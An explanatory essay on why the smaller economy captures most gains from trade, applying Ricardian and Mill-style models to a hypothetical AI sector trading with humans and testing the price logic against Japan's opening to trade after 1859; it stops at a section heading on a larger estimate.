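# Why the smaller economy captures most gains from trade, and whether this would hold for humans trading with AI

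## Comparative advantage, trade prices and the claim about humans and AI

An economy has a comparative advantage in a good if it can make that good at a lower opportunity cost than its trading partner, meaning that it gives up less of other goods to produce one more unit. An economy can have a comparative advantage in something even if it is worse than its partner at making everything. For two centuries, economists have used this idea to explain why both sides gain when a productive country trades with an unproductive one. Some economists and commentators now apply it to artificial intelligence, arguing that people will still have something worth selling even if AI systems come to outperform them at every task.

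Trade theory also predicts that when one partner is far larger than the other, they trade at close to the prices the larger partner would have had alone, and nearly all the gains go to the smaller one. Suppose the AI sector (all production by AI systems, whether the income goes to the systems, their owners or both) grew far beyond what people produce. Humanity would then be the smaller partner and, in theory, would receive nearly all the gains from trade. In practice, this depends on conditions that are easy to overlook when countries trade with each other, but that can't readily be assumed when people trade with AI.

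### Ricardo's two countries

The standard example of comparative advantage comes from "On Foreign Trade", a chapter of David Ricardo's *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). In England, a certain quantity of cloth takes the labour of 100 men for a year, and a certain quantity of wine takes the labour of 120. Portugal needs less labour for both, with 90 men for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine.

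In autarky, when an economy does not trade with any other, England needs 220 men for a year to produce one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs 170. If England instead makes two units of cloth, Portugal makes two units of wine, and they swap one unit of cloth for one of wine, each country consumes what it did before, but England needs only 200 men and Portugal 160. The labour each country saves is its gain from trade. More generally, an economy's gain from trade is the rise in its real income compared with autarky.

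Ricardo chose the one-for-one price and gave no reason for it. In England, a unit of cloth is worth five-sixths of a unit of wine, because the 100 men who make it could have made that much wine instead. In Portugal it is worth nine-eighths. These are the autarky prices, the relative prices of the goods inside each economy when it does not trade. English sellers will not take less than five-sixths of a unit of wine for a unit of cloth, and Portuguese buyers will not give more than nine-eighths. Viner (1937) pointed out in *Studies in the Theory of International Trade* that England would take the whole gain at nine-eighths and Portugal the whole gain at five-sixths. Ricardo's price lies almost exactly halfway, and Viner doubted that the early writers who split the gain so evenly meant anything by it.

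The example shows that both sides can gain from trade. It doesn't show how much each side gains, because that depends on the terms of trade, which are the amount of imports an economy gets for each unit it exports.

### Mill's answer: demand on both sides

Later economists took their explanation of the price from John Stuart Mill's *The Principles of Political Economy* (Book III, chapter 18). Mill supposed that 10 yards of cloth took as much labour to make as 15 yards of linen in England, and as much as 20 in Germany. The price of 10 yards of cloth must then lie between 15 and 20 yards of linen. If the price starts at 17, and German buyers want 10,000 yards of cloth while English buyers want 17,000 yards of linen, the two purchases are equal in value and the price doesn't change. But if English buyers want only 13,600 yards of linen at that price, the Germans can get only 8,000 yards of cloth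 in exchange, so they bid the price up, say to 18. At 18, the English want more linen (16,200 yards), the Germans want less cloth (9,000 yards), and the purchases match again. Mill called this rule, that the price settles where the two purchases are equal in value, the Equation of International Demand.

In the third edition of 1852, after criticism from his friend William Thornton, Mill added a second influence, which was how much each country could supply once trade freed the labour and capital that used to make the imported good. In his revised example, 100 yards of cloth cost as much as 100 yards of linen in England and 200 in Germany. He also assumed, for simplicity, that each country spends a fixed amount on the imported good whatever its price. England stops making linen and can then make a million yards of cloth for export. The division of the gain depends on how much cloth Germany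 consumed before trade.

| German cloth consumption before trade (yards) | Linen England gets for its million yards of cloth | England's gain | Germany's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 yards | 1,000,000 yards of linen | none |
| 800,000 | 1,600,000 yards | 600,000 yards of linen | 200,000 yards of cloth |
| 500,000 | 1,000,000 yards | none | 500,000 yards of cloth |

The larger the German market is relative to what England can send, the more of the gain goes to England.

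Mill concluded from the theory that the richest countries, other things being equal, "gain the least by a given amount of foreign commerce". Their people buy more of everything, including foreign goods, and this demand turns the terms of trade against them. He added that rich countries usually still gain more in total because they trade more, though they gain less on each article. Mill was writing about wealth, and he did not say what happens when one partner is many times the size of the other.

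### Graham's objection and the small economy

The American economist Frank Graham objected in *The Theory of International Values Re-examined* (1923) that Mill's exposition "turns on an exceptional rather than a normal case". As Viner reports the argument, which Joseph Shield Nicholson had made earlier, two countries trading two goods will both get a substantial share of the gain only if the countries are roughly equal in size and the goods roughly equal in importance. Otherwise the price settles at or near the larger country's own cost ratio, and the smaller country gets all or nearly all the gain.

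Viner accepted the reasoning but thought it only partly fair to Mill, because the passages Graham attacked came from essays written two decades before the 1852 addition, which already contains the same answer. In a note to that addition, Mill considered a Germany that consumes 1,200,000 yards of cloth. England can supply only a million, so German weavers go on making the other 200,000, and their costs seem bound to set the price of all the cloth. Mill expected England to respond by importing more kinds of goods from Germany and moving the freed labour into cloth until it could fill the market, after which it might have to share the gain. A small enough country would run out of labour before reaching that point.

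An economy is small if its buying and selling do not move the prices at which it trades. The small-economy result is that such an economy captures most of the gains from trade. The textbook chapter *Technology and International Income Distribution* illustrates this with a world of only the United States and Mexico. Mexican growers have the comparative advantage in tomatoes but cannot supply every American, so some American growers stay in business and the price has to cover their costs. Mexico sells at that price, although it gives up less to grow a tomato than the United States does, and it pays for American goods only what they cost Americans to make. Americans trade at the prices they would have had without trade, so they gain almost nothing.

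This doesn't require anyone to be generous. Another textbook treatment, *The Motivation for International Trade and Specialization*, illustrates the process with cheese and wine. American cheese makers notice that their cheese trades for more wine in France, and one after another they start selling there. French wine makers start selling in America. Each sale narrows the gap between the two countries' prices, and trade stops growing when the gap closes. If the American workforce is much larger, French supply and demand barely affect American prices, so most of the price change happens in France.

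Graham (1932), in *The Theory of International Values*, argued that a country's size does not in itself affect how countries divide the real gains from trade. If a country were split into two identical halves, each half would trade with the outside world on the same terms as before. He held that the gains depend on how far an economy's own cost ratios are from world prices: "A Jack-of-all-trades gains little by trading while specialists gain much." He conceded a "scintilla of truth" in the older view that small countries gain more, because a very small country can put all its labour into the one good where its advantage is greatest and import the rest. In his alternative to Mill's model, which has many countries and many goods, demand has very little effect on prices. Economists largely forgot this model, as *Graham's Theory of International Values Revisited* (2021) recounts.

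Graham's point limits the small-economy result but doesn't overturn it. Being small lets an economy trade at its large partner's prices. If those prices are close to the ones it would have without trade, it will capture nearly all the gains from trade, but those gains will be very small.

A large share of the gains from trade does not imply a large share of total income, or a high wage. An economy that produces one ten-thousandth of the world's output can capture all the gains and still have a tiny fraction of the world's income. Wages depend heavily on how much an hour of work produces. Mill imagined England and France both selling cloth to Germany at 10 yards for 17 of linen, with French cloth taking twice as much labour to make. Both countries trade on the same terms, but France has to work twice as much for the same linen. *Technology and International Income Distribution* shows that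 a country whose workers are more productive in every industry must pay the higher wage, however the two countries share the gains.

### The autarky guarantee

Whatever the partners' sizes, trade cannot leave an economy as a whole worse off than autarky, because the economy could refuse to trade. This more modest claim is the autarky guarantee. Viner argued that people who specialise voluntarily stop before the last unit they export is worth more than what they get for it, so there can be "loss to neither" country, provided that prices inside each country are proportional to real costs.

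The guarantee compares an economy that trades with the same economy not trading, at the same date and with the same endowment. An endowment is everything an economy owns that it can use in production, including labour, skills, land, energy and capital. An economy can therefore still become worse off from one year to the next. Ricardo described an England that discovers a better way to make wine. Although nothing changes in Portugal, its wine exports stop, and it probably has to go back to making its own cloth. The Portuguese are then no worse off than they would be without trade, but they are worse off than they were while the trade lasted.

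For humanity, autarky would mean people trading among themselves, without AI systems, using whatever land and energy they still held. The guarantee applies only to an economy as a whole. Some people within it can lose from trade while others gain more than those people lose, and the guarantee doesn't require anyone to compensate the losers.

### The claim about AI

In 2025 and 2026, people making this argument usually start from the scarcity of compute, the computing capacity that AI systems run on. An hour of compute used for a task people can do is unavailable for another task where AI has a larger advantage over people. It therefore makes sense to leave some work to people, however good AI becomes.

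An essay published on the economics website Econlib in spring 2026 applies comparative advantage to humans and AI, using the example of a master weaver who is twice as fast as his apprentice at everything. The apprentice still winds the bobbins, because winding them would take the master away from the loom. Human workers have limited time and AI systems have limited compute, so both have opportunity costs. The economics writer Noah Smith and Seb Krier, who writes on AI policy, have made similar arguments.

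The Econlib essay concedes that comparative advantage does not settle how the two sides divide the gains. It also concedes that sufficiently cheap compute would pull wages down, a possibility it takes from a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo. On wages, it replies that compute will stay scarce, because going from today's chips to a transistor gate one carbon atom wide would improve density only 140-fold. But 140 is a ratio of lengths, and if chip makers shrank components by that factor in both directions, they could fit about 20,000 times as many on the same area. The essay is more convincing when it says that cheaper compute brings new uses and so new demand. Even so, anyone with the money can order more chips, so compute isn't scarce in the same way as a master weaver, who can't be duplicated on short notice.

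The small-economy result seems to answer the first concession, because if people are the small partner, they should get nearly all the gains. But "people" can mean two groups here.

If AI systems trade on their own account, owning resources, selling what they make and spending the proceeds, then the small economy is humanity as a whole, with all its land and capital, and the autarky guarantee covers people collectively. If AI systems are instead property, as they are at present, their income goes to the companies and shareholders that own them. The small economy is then only the people who live by their labour, and their endowment is mostly labour and skill. Under autarky, they would have to provide for themselves with hardly any land, machines or energy of their own. A guarantee that trade will not leave them worse off than that gives them little protection. Total human income could still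 be enormous, because it includes the income of AI's owners.

### Conditions behind the result

Under either reading, the small-economy result and the autarky guarantee need the following conditions, most of which the textbook examples build in.

- Separate relative costs. The partners' opportunity costs must differ, and go on differing. When Ricardo's England learns to make wine cheaply, the difference disappears and the trade with it. An AI system that can learn any human skill might have the same effect.
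- Constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output, so size alone brings no advantage. If unit costs fell as the AI sector grew, its prices would no longer be a fixed yardstick for the small partner, and being large would be an advantage in itself.
- Many competing traders. The price reaches the large partner's cost ratio because sellers undercut one another and buyers outbid one another. A single company selling AI services, or a single buyer of human work, could hold the price away from that point and keep the gain.
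- Own resources. Each side keeps its endowment and trades only what it makes. Ricardo thought that if capital and labour moved freely, English producers would do best to go to Portugal and make both goods there. He relied on people's attachment to home, and their distrust of foreign governments, to prevent it. No such border keeps land, energy and capital on the human side of an economy that people share with AI systems.
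- Cheap dealing. Mill observed that many goods never cross a frontier because carriage would cost more than the trade saves. The equivalent for AI is the compute and delay that go into instructing a person, waiting for the work and checking it.
- Freedom to refuse. The autarky guarantee holds only for a partner that can walk away and live on what it owns. A stronger party that can seize the weaker party's land has no need to offer it a price.

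## A two-good economy in which the AI sector outgrows humanity

A small example can meet all of these conditions while changing only the size of the AI sector. Its two products are care, which covers work such as nursing and childcare, and goods, which covers everything made in factories. A human hour produces 1 unit of care or 1 unit of goods. A machine-hour, which is an hour of compute, produces 10 units of care or 100 of goods. There are 100 human hours and M machine-hours, and humans and the AI sector each spend half of their income on care and half on goods.

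AI is 10 times as productive as people in care and 100 times as productive in goods. To make one more unit of care, people give up 1 unit of goods and the AI sector gives up 10, so people have the comparative advantage in care. Without trade, these would also be the two sides' prices of care, measured in goods. When they trade, the price must lie between 1 and 10.

The arithmetic is the same whether AI systems or companies own the machine-hours. If companies own them, "people" below means those who earn their living by working.

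### The price of care

Let p be the price of a unit of care, measured in goods. As M grows, p stays at 1 at first, then rises to 10 and stays there.

While M is below 1, the AI sector is too small to make all the goods that buyers want. It puts every machine-hour into goods, where its advantage is greatest, and people make the remaining goods and all the care. With half a machine-hour, for example, it makes 50 units of goods. World income, counted in goods, is 150, so buyers want 75 units of each product, and people spend 75 hours on care and 25 on goods. Because people make both products, and an hour of their work yields one unit of either, care and goods must trade one for one.

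Once M reaches 1, people have stopped making goods. They make 100 units of care, and the AI sector makes 100 × M units of goods. Buyers spend equal amounts on the two products, so the two outputs must be equal in value:

100 × p = 100 × M, and therefore p = M.

This applies Mill's rule, that the price settles where the two sides' purchases are equal in value, to the simplest possible pattern of demand. A unit of care costs 2 units of goods when there are 2 machine-hours and 5 units when there are 5.

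The price stops rising when M reaches 10. If it went above 10, a machine-hour would earn more by producing 10 units of care than 100 units of goods, so the AI sector would shift some machine-hours into care, which would bring the price back down. Beyond that point, the AI sector makes both products. With 100 machine-hours, it puts 45 into care and 55 into goods. Including the 100 units of care that people provide, the economy produces 550 units of care and 5,500 units of goods, which are equal in value at a price of 10. Additional machine-hours increase both outputs but don't change the price.

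From this point on, the AI sector's own costs fix the price, and demand no longer affects it, so a stronger taste for care does not raise the human wage any further. If everyone spent nine-tenths of their income on care instead of half, the price would reach 10 much sooner, when M is only about 1.1, but would rise no further.

The price has a ceiling only because AI can make care. If it could not, the price would keep rising in proportion to M, and people would earn half of the world's income however large the AI sector became. People's share of income therefore depends largely on whether there are products that buyers will accept only from humans.

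### Who gets the gains

We compare the two sides by their real income. For buyers who always spend half their income on each product, the usual measure is the square root of (care consumed × goods consumed), which doubles when both quantities double.

Without trade, people spend 50 hours on each product and consume 50 units of each, so their real income is 50. When they trade, they make 100 units of care, keep 50 and sell the other 50 for 50 × p units of goods. Their real income is then 50 × √p, so trade multiplies it by √p.

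Without trade, the AI sector splits its machine-hours equally and consumes 5 × M units of care and 50 × M of goods, for a real income of about 15.8 × M. With trade, it consumes 50 × M units of goods and 50 × M / p of care, which multiplies its real income by √(10 / p).

The product of the two multipliers is always √10 (about 3.16), so a rise in the price of care moves gains from one side to the other. In the table, the share of the gains is the human increase in real income as a percentage of the sum of both sides' increases.

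| Machine-hours (M) | Price of care (p) | Human real income, compared with autarky | AI sector's real income, compared with autarky | Human share of the gains | Human share of world income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | × 1.00 | × 3.16 | 0% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | × 1.00 | × 3.16 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | × 1.41 | × 2.24 | 35% | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | × 2.24 | × 1.41 | 65% | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | × 3.16 | × 1.00 | 100% | 50% |
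| 100 | 10 | × 3.16 | × 1.00 | 100% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | × 3.16 | × 1.00 | 100% | 1% |

When the AI sector has a single machine-hour, it is the smaller economy and captures all the gains from trade. By the time it has 10, people are the smaller economy and capture all the gains, like the Mexican tomato growers.

In the middle of the table, where each side makes only one product, growth in the AI sector benefits both sides. Giri's *The Ricardian Trade Model* explains that a growing country would export and import more at the old prices, but its partner, which has not grown, would trade only as much as before. The price of the growing country's exports therefore has to fall, and the price of its imports has to rise. When the AI sector in the table grows from 2 machine-hours to 8, its total real income only doubles. Human real income also doubles, although people do the same work as before.

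The human gain also depends on how much people import. The multiplier is √p only because they spend half of their income on goods. If they spent nine-tenths of it on care, trade at a price of 10 would multiply their real income by just 1.26, because they would already make most of what they wanted. If they spent only a tenth on care, the multiplier would be 7.9.

### All of the gains, one per cent of the income

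In the last two columns of the table, as the number of machine-hours in the world rises from one to 1,000, people's share of the gains from trade rises from zero to 100%, while their share of all income falls from half to about 1%. At 1,000 machine-hours, each of people's 100 hours brings in 10 units of goods, for a total of 1,000, while the AI sector earns 100,000.

Trade helps people even there. Without it, their real income would be about 0.3% of the world total, so trade roughly triples their share. But although people receive all the gains from trade, those gains come to less than 1% of the world's real income, so humanity could still be accurately described as economically negligible.

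People do not become poorer as their share shrinks. They consume 50 units of care and 500 units of goods whether M is 10 or 1,000. Their wage is 10 units of goods an hour, ten times what they could make themselves in that time, but it has stopped growing while the rest of the economy continues to grow.

Once the AI sector is this much larger than humanity, even a small ownership stake in it is worth more to people than the most favourable price for their labour. Dornbusch, Fischer and Samuelson (1977) showed in *Comparative Advantage, Trade, and Payments in a Ricardian Model* that a steady transfer from one country to another doesn't change the terms of trade if both have the same tastes and nothing impedes trade, because the recipient spends the money just as the giver would have. If people in the example received 1% of the AI sector's income each year, they would get 1,000 units of goods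 when the sector has 1,000 machine-hours, which is as much as they earn from work. With 10,000 machine-hours, they would get ten times as much.

### Progress in everything, and progress in care alone

In this example, the AI sector has so far grown by adding machine-hours, but it could also grow by producing more per machine-hour. If the output of a machine-hour doubled in both products, to 20 units of care or 200 of goods, the effect on people would be the same as if M had doubled. When M is already above 10, there is no effect. The AI sector still gives up 10 units of goods for each unit of care it produces, so the human wage stays at 10 units of goods an hour.

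Measured in machine-hours, however, the human wage falls from as much as a tenth of a machine-hour per hour of work to as much as a twentieth. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result in a much fuller model, in which wages converge to the opportunity cost of the compute needed to replace the worker. In the two-good economy, replacing an hour of human care originally took a tenth of a machine-hour, which could have made 10 units of goods. After the doubling, it takes a twentieth, which can make the same 10 units.

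Anderson uses the same logic in *International Trade Theory* to answer a common worry about China. A firm that becomes 10% more productive gains a 10% cost advantage over its competitors. But if all of China becomes 10% more productive, Chinese wages rise relative to American ones, and each country most likely keeps exporting the same goods.

The outcome is different if AI improves only at care. Suppose machine-hours are plentiful and each still makes 100 units of goods, but the amount of care each can make rises from 10 units towards 100.

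| Care per machine-hour | Price of care | Human wage (goods per hour) | Human real income, compared with autarky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | × 3.16 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | × 2.24 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | × 1.41 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | × 1.00 |

Between the first row and the last, people's real income falls by more than two-thirds, while the AI sector's more than triples. People are still no worse off than they would be without trade. The same was true of the Portuguese in Ricardo's example when the English learned to make wine, but here the loss is gradual.

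People's gain from trade depends on how uneven AI's lead is across products, not on how good AI is at care in absolute terms. The gain disappears when the lead is the same in every product. If a machine-hour could make 1,000 units of care and still only 100 of goods, the AI sector would have the comparative advantage in care. People would switch to making goods, each unit of goods would buy 10 units of care, and their real income would again be 3.16 times the autarky level.

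Dornbusch and colleagues examined a related case in which a less productive country adopts a more productive country's best technology. The less productive country must benefit. The more productive one may lose, and must lose if the transfer is complete, because both countries then have the same relative costs and no reason to trade. Unlike the country that loses in that case, people in the care example start out less productive, but the same levelling of relative costs hurts them.

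### A partner that can do without the trade

When M is 10 or more, the AI sector's real income is the same whether or not it trades with people. For example, with 1,000 machine-hours, it buys 50 units of care from people for 500 units of goods, which take 5 machine-hours to make. If people stopped trading, the AI sector could use those 5 machine-hours to produce the 50 units of care itself, and its consumption would not change. People would have to make their own goods, and would have 50 units of goods instead of 500.

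People receive the full 10 units of goods for a unit of care because the AI sector makes some of its own care, giving up 10 units of goods for each unit. For the same reason, it does not need people's care. A textbook would normally present the large partner's zero gain as a harmless curiosity. The economist Alan Deardorff, for instance, describes the equilibrium in which one country makes both goods as one where that country neither gains nor loses from trade. The zero gain may be harmless between countries that already have treaties and shipping lines.

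Because the AI sector in the example only breaks even on trade with people, it would have no economic reason to continue if anything got in the way. Any cost of dealing with people, however small, would have to come out of the price they receive. The AI sector breaks even only because its many traders compete with one another, so its buyers could do better by acting together. *An Inframarginal Analysis of the Ricardian Model*, by Cheng, Sachs and Yang, found that the country making both goods would want to impose a tariff, while the specialised country would prefer free trade even if its partner did not reciprocate.

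### From two products to many

With only two products, the price stops abruptly at 10 and the AI sector's gain falls to exactly zero. Dornbusch and colleagues removed this abruptness by assuming a continuous range of products. Their model, now a standard way to analyse trade between two countries, confirms the small-economy result in a smoother form.

The model works with wages instead of prices, and trade keeps the ratio between two countries' wages within a range. In Anderson's example, a bushel of wheat takes 2 hours of labour at home and 4 abroad, and a pound of cheese takes 3 hours at home and 8 abroad. The foreign wage must then lie between three-eighths and one-half of the home wage. If it were above one-half, the home country could make both products more cheaply, and foreign workers would have nothing to sell until their wage fell. If it were below three-eighths, foreign workers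 could undersell the home country in both.

By the same reasoning, a human hour in the care example earns between a hundredth and a tenth of what a machine-hour earns. The lower limit is the ratio of human to AI productivity in goods, where humans are least productive relative to AI, and the upper limit is the same ratio in care, where they are most productive relative to AI. As the AI sector grows, the human wage moves from the bottom of this range to the top. The trade is in effect an exchange of human hours for machine-hours. Wilson (1980) proved in *On the General Structure of Ricardian Models with a Continuum of Goods* that the many-goods model can always be reduced to such an exchange, in which each country in effect trades its own labour for that of others.

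Now let the products run along a line from 0 to 1, in order of human comparative advantage. Let A(z) be the output of product z from an hour of human work, divided by the output from a machine-hour. A(z) is highest at 0 and falls steadily along the line. Two conditions determine the outcome.

The first comes from costs. Buyers get each product from whichever side makes it more cheaply. People therefore make everything from 0 up to some borderline product z, and the AI sector makes everything beyond it. At the borderline the two sides' costs are equal, so

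human wage / earnings of a machine-hour = A(z).

The other condition comes from demand. Let s(z) be the fraction of their income that buyers spend on the products from 0 to z. People earn this fraction of world income, and the AI sector earns the rest. With L human hours and M machine-hours, dividing each side's income by its hours gives

human wage / earnings of a machine-hour = [s(z) / (1 − s(z))] × (M / L).

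As z increases, the right-hand side of the first condition falls and that of the second rises, so the two sides are equal at only one value of z. That value determines both the relative wage and the division of work.

As M grows, the AI sector demands more human-made products at the old wage than people have hours to supply, so the human wage rises. AI can then make the products nearest the borderline more cheaply than people can, and the AI sector takes them over. People move into the products where they are most productive relative to AI. Their relative wage keeps rising, but it can never exceed A(0), their highest productivity ratio, because at a higher wage AI would make everything more cheaply.

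The second condition then implies that s(z), the human share of world income, shrinks towards zero as M grows without limit, because the relative wage stays below A(0). The borderline moves towards 0 and the relative wage approaches A(0). Dornbusch and colleagues likewise noted that a country whose relative size shrinks has a higher income per head but a smaller share of world income.

Alfaro (2023), in *Ricardo with a Continuum of Goods and Two Countries*, derives a formula for the gain from trade. For each product j that people import, the formula divides the hours they would need to make it by the hours they must work to buy it. This ratio is A(z) / A(j), where z is the borderline product. The logarithm of the factor by which trade multiplies people's real income is the spending-weighted average of the logarithms of these ratios, with a logarithm of zero for products people still make.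 A larger partner raises the human wage, so people work fewer hours to buy each import.

As a numerical example, suppose that AI's lead over people grows by equal proportions along the line, from 10-fold at one end to 100-fold at the other. Also assume that buyers spread their spending evenly over all products and that there are again 100 human hours. The two conditions and Alfaro's formula then give these results.

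| Machine-hours (M) | Human wage, in machine-hours | Human real income, compared with autarky | AI sector's real income, compared with autarky | Human share of the gains | Share of products people make, and of world income they earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | × 1.13 | × 1.70 | 37% | 68% |
| 10 | 0.048 | × 1.70 | × 1.13 | 63% | 32% |
| 100 | 0.084 | × 2.67 | × 1.01 | 88% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.098 | × 3.09 | × 1.0001 | 98% | 1% |

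As the AI sector grows, people's wage and real income slowly approach the same limits as before, a tenth of a machine-hour and 3.16 times the autarky level. When the AI sector has 10 machine-hours, people take 63% of the gains from trade, compared with all of them in the two-good example. The AI sector always gains something too, because it saves a little on every product that people make more cheaply. But when it has 1,000 machine-hours, this saving adds only about 0.01% to its real income, so almost any friction would outweigh it.

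Uniform AI progress helps people a little more here than in the two-good example. Doubling the output of every machine-hour has the same effect on their real income as doubling M, and it always brings some gain because their income never quite reaches the ceiling. Dornbusch and colleagues found that a country always benefits when its partner becomes more productive in everything by the same proportion, provided that people buy the same mix of products at every level of income. The partner usually benefits too, but under some patterns of demand its export prices can fall so far that it ends up poorer.

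The many-goods model also assumes that every worker can do every job and can change jobs at no cost. In the last row of the table, all 100 human hours go into 1% of the products. A nurse and an accountant would both have to switch to making those products and be as good at it as anyone else. If workers couldn't do this, some would earn much less than the model's single wage, even if the average stayed high.

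If workers are that flexible, though, having many products protects them from AI progress that affects only a few. Suppose AI pulls further ahead in just the 1% of products that people make when there are 1,000 machine-hours. People would switch to the products with the next smallest AI lead, which is only slightly more than 10-fold, and their wage would hardly change. To cut the highest wage they can earn from a tenth of a machine-hour to a twentieth, AI would need at least a 20-fold lead in all of the products where its lead is now smaller than that, about 30% of the total. This would take a long time if AI improved at one narrow task at a time, but it might happen in a single step if AI acquired a broadly useful skill, such as dexterity.

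## Japan after 1859: a closed economy meets world prices

Testing the price rule from the two-good economy against history requires an economy's prices from both before and after it began to trade. Such cases are rare because market economies nearly always trade with someone, and the closed economies of the twentieth century were command or war economies, whose prices were a poor guide to costs. Japan is the best exception. It had working markets and hardly any foreign trade for two centuries, then moved to almost free trade within seven years.

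### The opening

From the 1630s, Japan's military rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, forbade their subjects to leave the country and admitted only Chinese and Dutch merchants. The Dutch could send one ship a year to a small island in Nagasaki harbour, where agents of the shogun's treasury bought the cargo. *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* (Bernhofen and Brown, 2005) puts exports in the mid-1840s at 1.2 cents per person a year and imports at 0.4 cents. In 1860, the first full year of open trade, exports were 17 cents per person and imports 7.2 cents.

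An American naval squadron arrived in Japan in 1853. Britain had recently defeated China in the First Opium War, and Japan was too weak to resist. Treaties signed in 1858 required it to open several ports by July 1859. They also capped its tariffs and export taxes at 5%, as Bernhofen and Brown note in a later summary of their work. The shogunate still tried to limit sales of raw silk but gave up in 1864, when Western ships shelled shore batteries at Shimonoseki. By 1866, tariffs averaged between 2% and 3.5%, so they did little to shield Japanese producers from foreign prices.

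### Silk, cotton and iron

Those prices were very different from Japan's. Between the 1780s and 1840, industrialisation had cut the real price of cotton cloth and yarn by three-quarters and that of iron by three-fifths, while the Japanese still spun cotton by hand. Once trade opened, foreign merchants bid up the price of silk and tea, and cheap imports undercut local cotton and iron. By 1869, the real price of silk products had doubled, and many of the goods Japan now imported were 30% to 75% cheaper.

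*A direct test of the Stolper-Samuelson Theorem* (Bernhofen, Brown and Tanimoto, 2012) compares the prices of 17 goods in the early 1850s and the early 1870s, after removing general inflation. Silkworm eggs rose by 74% and raw silk by 47%, while bar iron fell by 31% and cotton yarn by 68%. The yarn figure may be too large, because the silk and yarn changes together imply that the price of silk relative to yarn rose to 4.6 times its earlier level, but the paper also reports that this ratio rose by only about two-thirds.

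These price movements match what the small-economy result predicts for the small partner. The evidence on the large partner is thinner, because Bernhofen and Brown assume that Japan was too small to affect world prices and do not measure how much its customers and suppliers gained. Japan's case therefore shows how far a small economy's prices can move and how much it can gain from trade, but not its share of the total gains.

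### Gold for silver

The price of gold moved too, but Japan lost from the adjustment. Its silver coins circulated at a face value far above the value of their metal. The American Numismatic Society's *Gold Coinage in Pre-Meiji Japan* explains that the government could overvalue one metal without driving the other out of circulation because the economy was nearly closed. Four silver ichibu coins exchanged for one koban, a coin containing about 6.3 grams of gold.

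The bullion dealer BullionStar calculated what a foreigner could gain by exchanging Mexican silver dollars, the usual currency of trade in East Asia, for gold koban. If each dollar bought one ichibu, four dollars bought one koban. The gold in a koban sold abroad for about 98 grams of silver, the amount in four dollars, so the foreigner would have gained nothing.

The American negotiator, Townsend Harris, secured a rule that foreign and Japanese coins would exchange weight for weight. A dollar weighed about as much as three ichibu, so four dollars bought twelve ichibu. Those bought three kobans, which were worth about twelve dollars abroad. Before expenses, a trader could triple his money in one round trip. Gold coin left the country for several months, until the shogunate issued a new koban in 1860 with about a third as much gold. *Reconsidering the Yokohama "Gold Rush" of 1859* (Bytheway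 and Chaiklin, 2016) contrasts Harris's commercial treaty with the fairly harmless treaty of 1854, which only let foreign ships call for supplies.

A small economy gains from the gap between its own prices and the world's only if its sellers can charge more when foreign buyers arrive. Competing buyers raised the price of Japanese silk until sellers received close to its value abroad. But the price of a koban, a gold coin, was fixed at four silver ichibu, and the treaty obliged the government to supply ichibu cheaply. While those terms lasted, foreigners bought gold at Japan's old price and kept the difference.

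### A test of what Japan exported

Bernhofen and Brown (2004), in *A Direct Test of the Theory of Comparative Advantage*, asked whether Japan exported what had been cheap at home. When there are many goods, the theory makes no firm prediction about any single one. Japan exported copper in the 1870s, for instance, even though copper's real price had fallen by about a third. The theory does predict that an economy will, on average, export what was cheap at home and import what was expensive, so its total imports should be worth more than its total exports when both are valued at autarky prices.

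They took prices from 1851 to 1853, the last years before Perry's squadron forced Japan to open its ports, and applied them to the goods that Japan traded in each year from 1868 to 1875. At those prices, imports were worth more than exports in all eight years. If the direction of trade had nothing to do with autarky prices, and each year were like a coin toss, the chance of this happening would be one in 256. Bernhofen (2005), in *The Empirics of Comparative Advantage*, therefore rejects chance as an explanation with 99.6% confidence. That overstates the evidence, because the eight years share one set of old prices and much the same pattern of trade, so they aren't independent trials.

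The test also works only if prices in the early 1850s are a fair guide to what Japan's prices would have been around 1870 if it had stayed closed. There is good reason to think they are, because steam power had reached only a few mines and government works, weavers used imported yarn on their old hand looms, and the population grew by only about 8% between the 1850s and the end of the 1870s.

### What the trade was worth

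The 2005 study used the same autarky prices to estimate the gain. It defined the gain as the extra income Japan's people would have needed in 1851–53 to afford what they could have consumed with trade. This amount is at most the value of imports minus the value of exports, both at those prices.

In Ricardo's example, England's wine imports are worth a year's work by 120 men at autarky costs, and its cloth exports a year's work by 100. The difference is exactly the labour England saves, because its costs stay constant however much cloth it makes. If costs rise as an economy expands its export industries, the true gain is smaller than this difference. Bernhofen and Brown think this effect was small in Japan. Raw silk output more than doubled within ten years, yet the price of silk relative to rice, after almost tripling, settled at about 50% above its old level.

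They found old market prices for 52 of the main traded goods, covering 96.5% of exports by value and 61% of imports. For most other goods, they worked backwards from later trade prices. Woollen cloth and muskets were harder to price, because Japan kept no sheep and its gun-making had stagnated for two centuries. For these, they used the prices the Dutch had charged for small shipments, adjusted for inflation and, for cloth, the shogun's mark-up.

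The estimated gain averaged 0.219 ryō per person a year (the ryō was the unit of account represented by one koban). Almost two-thirds of this, 0.141 ryō, came from woollens and muskets. Goods with recorded autarky prices contributed only 0.037 ryō, and their contribution was slightly negative in 1868 and 1872. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the prices a few buyers had paid for woollens and muskets when these were rare. Few people would have paid such prices for the much larger quantities Japan later imported, so the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

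There are no national accounts for the early 1850s, so Bernhofen and Brown projected income forward from an 1840 estimate for Chōshū, a prosperous southern domain, and backward from national figures for 1878–82, using growth rates between 0.15% and 2% a year. This gave an income of roughly 2.4 to 4.1 ryō per person, and a gain of between 5.4% and 9.1% of gross domestic product (GDP). They concluded that the gain was at most 8% or 9%, and later put it at about 7%.

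This figure is no higher, even though Japan's main export had doubled in price, because Japan imported so little. Even in the mid-1870s, imports came to less than 4% of its GDP. If a country spends 4% of its income on imports that would have cost three times as much to make at home, it saves about 8% of its income. Trade does little to make the other things people consume cheaper, because those are still produced at home.

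### Huber's much larger estimate

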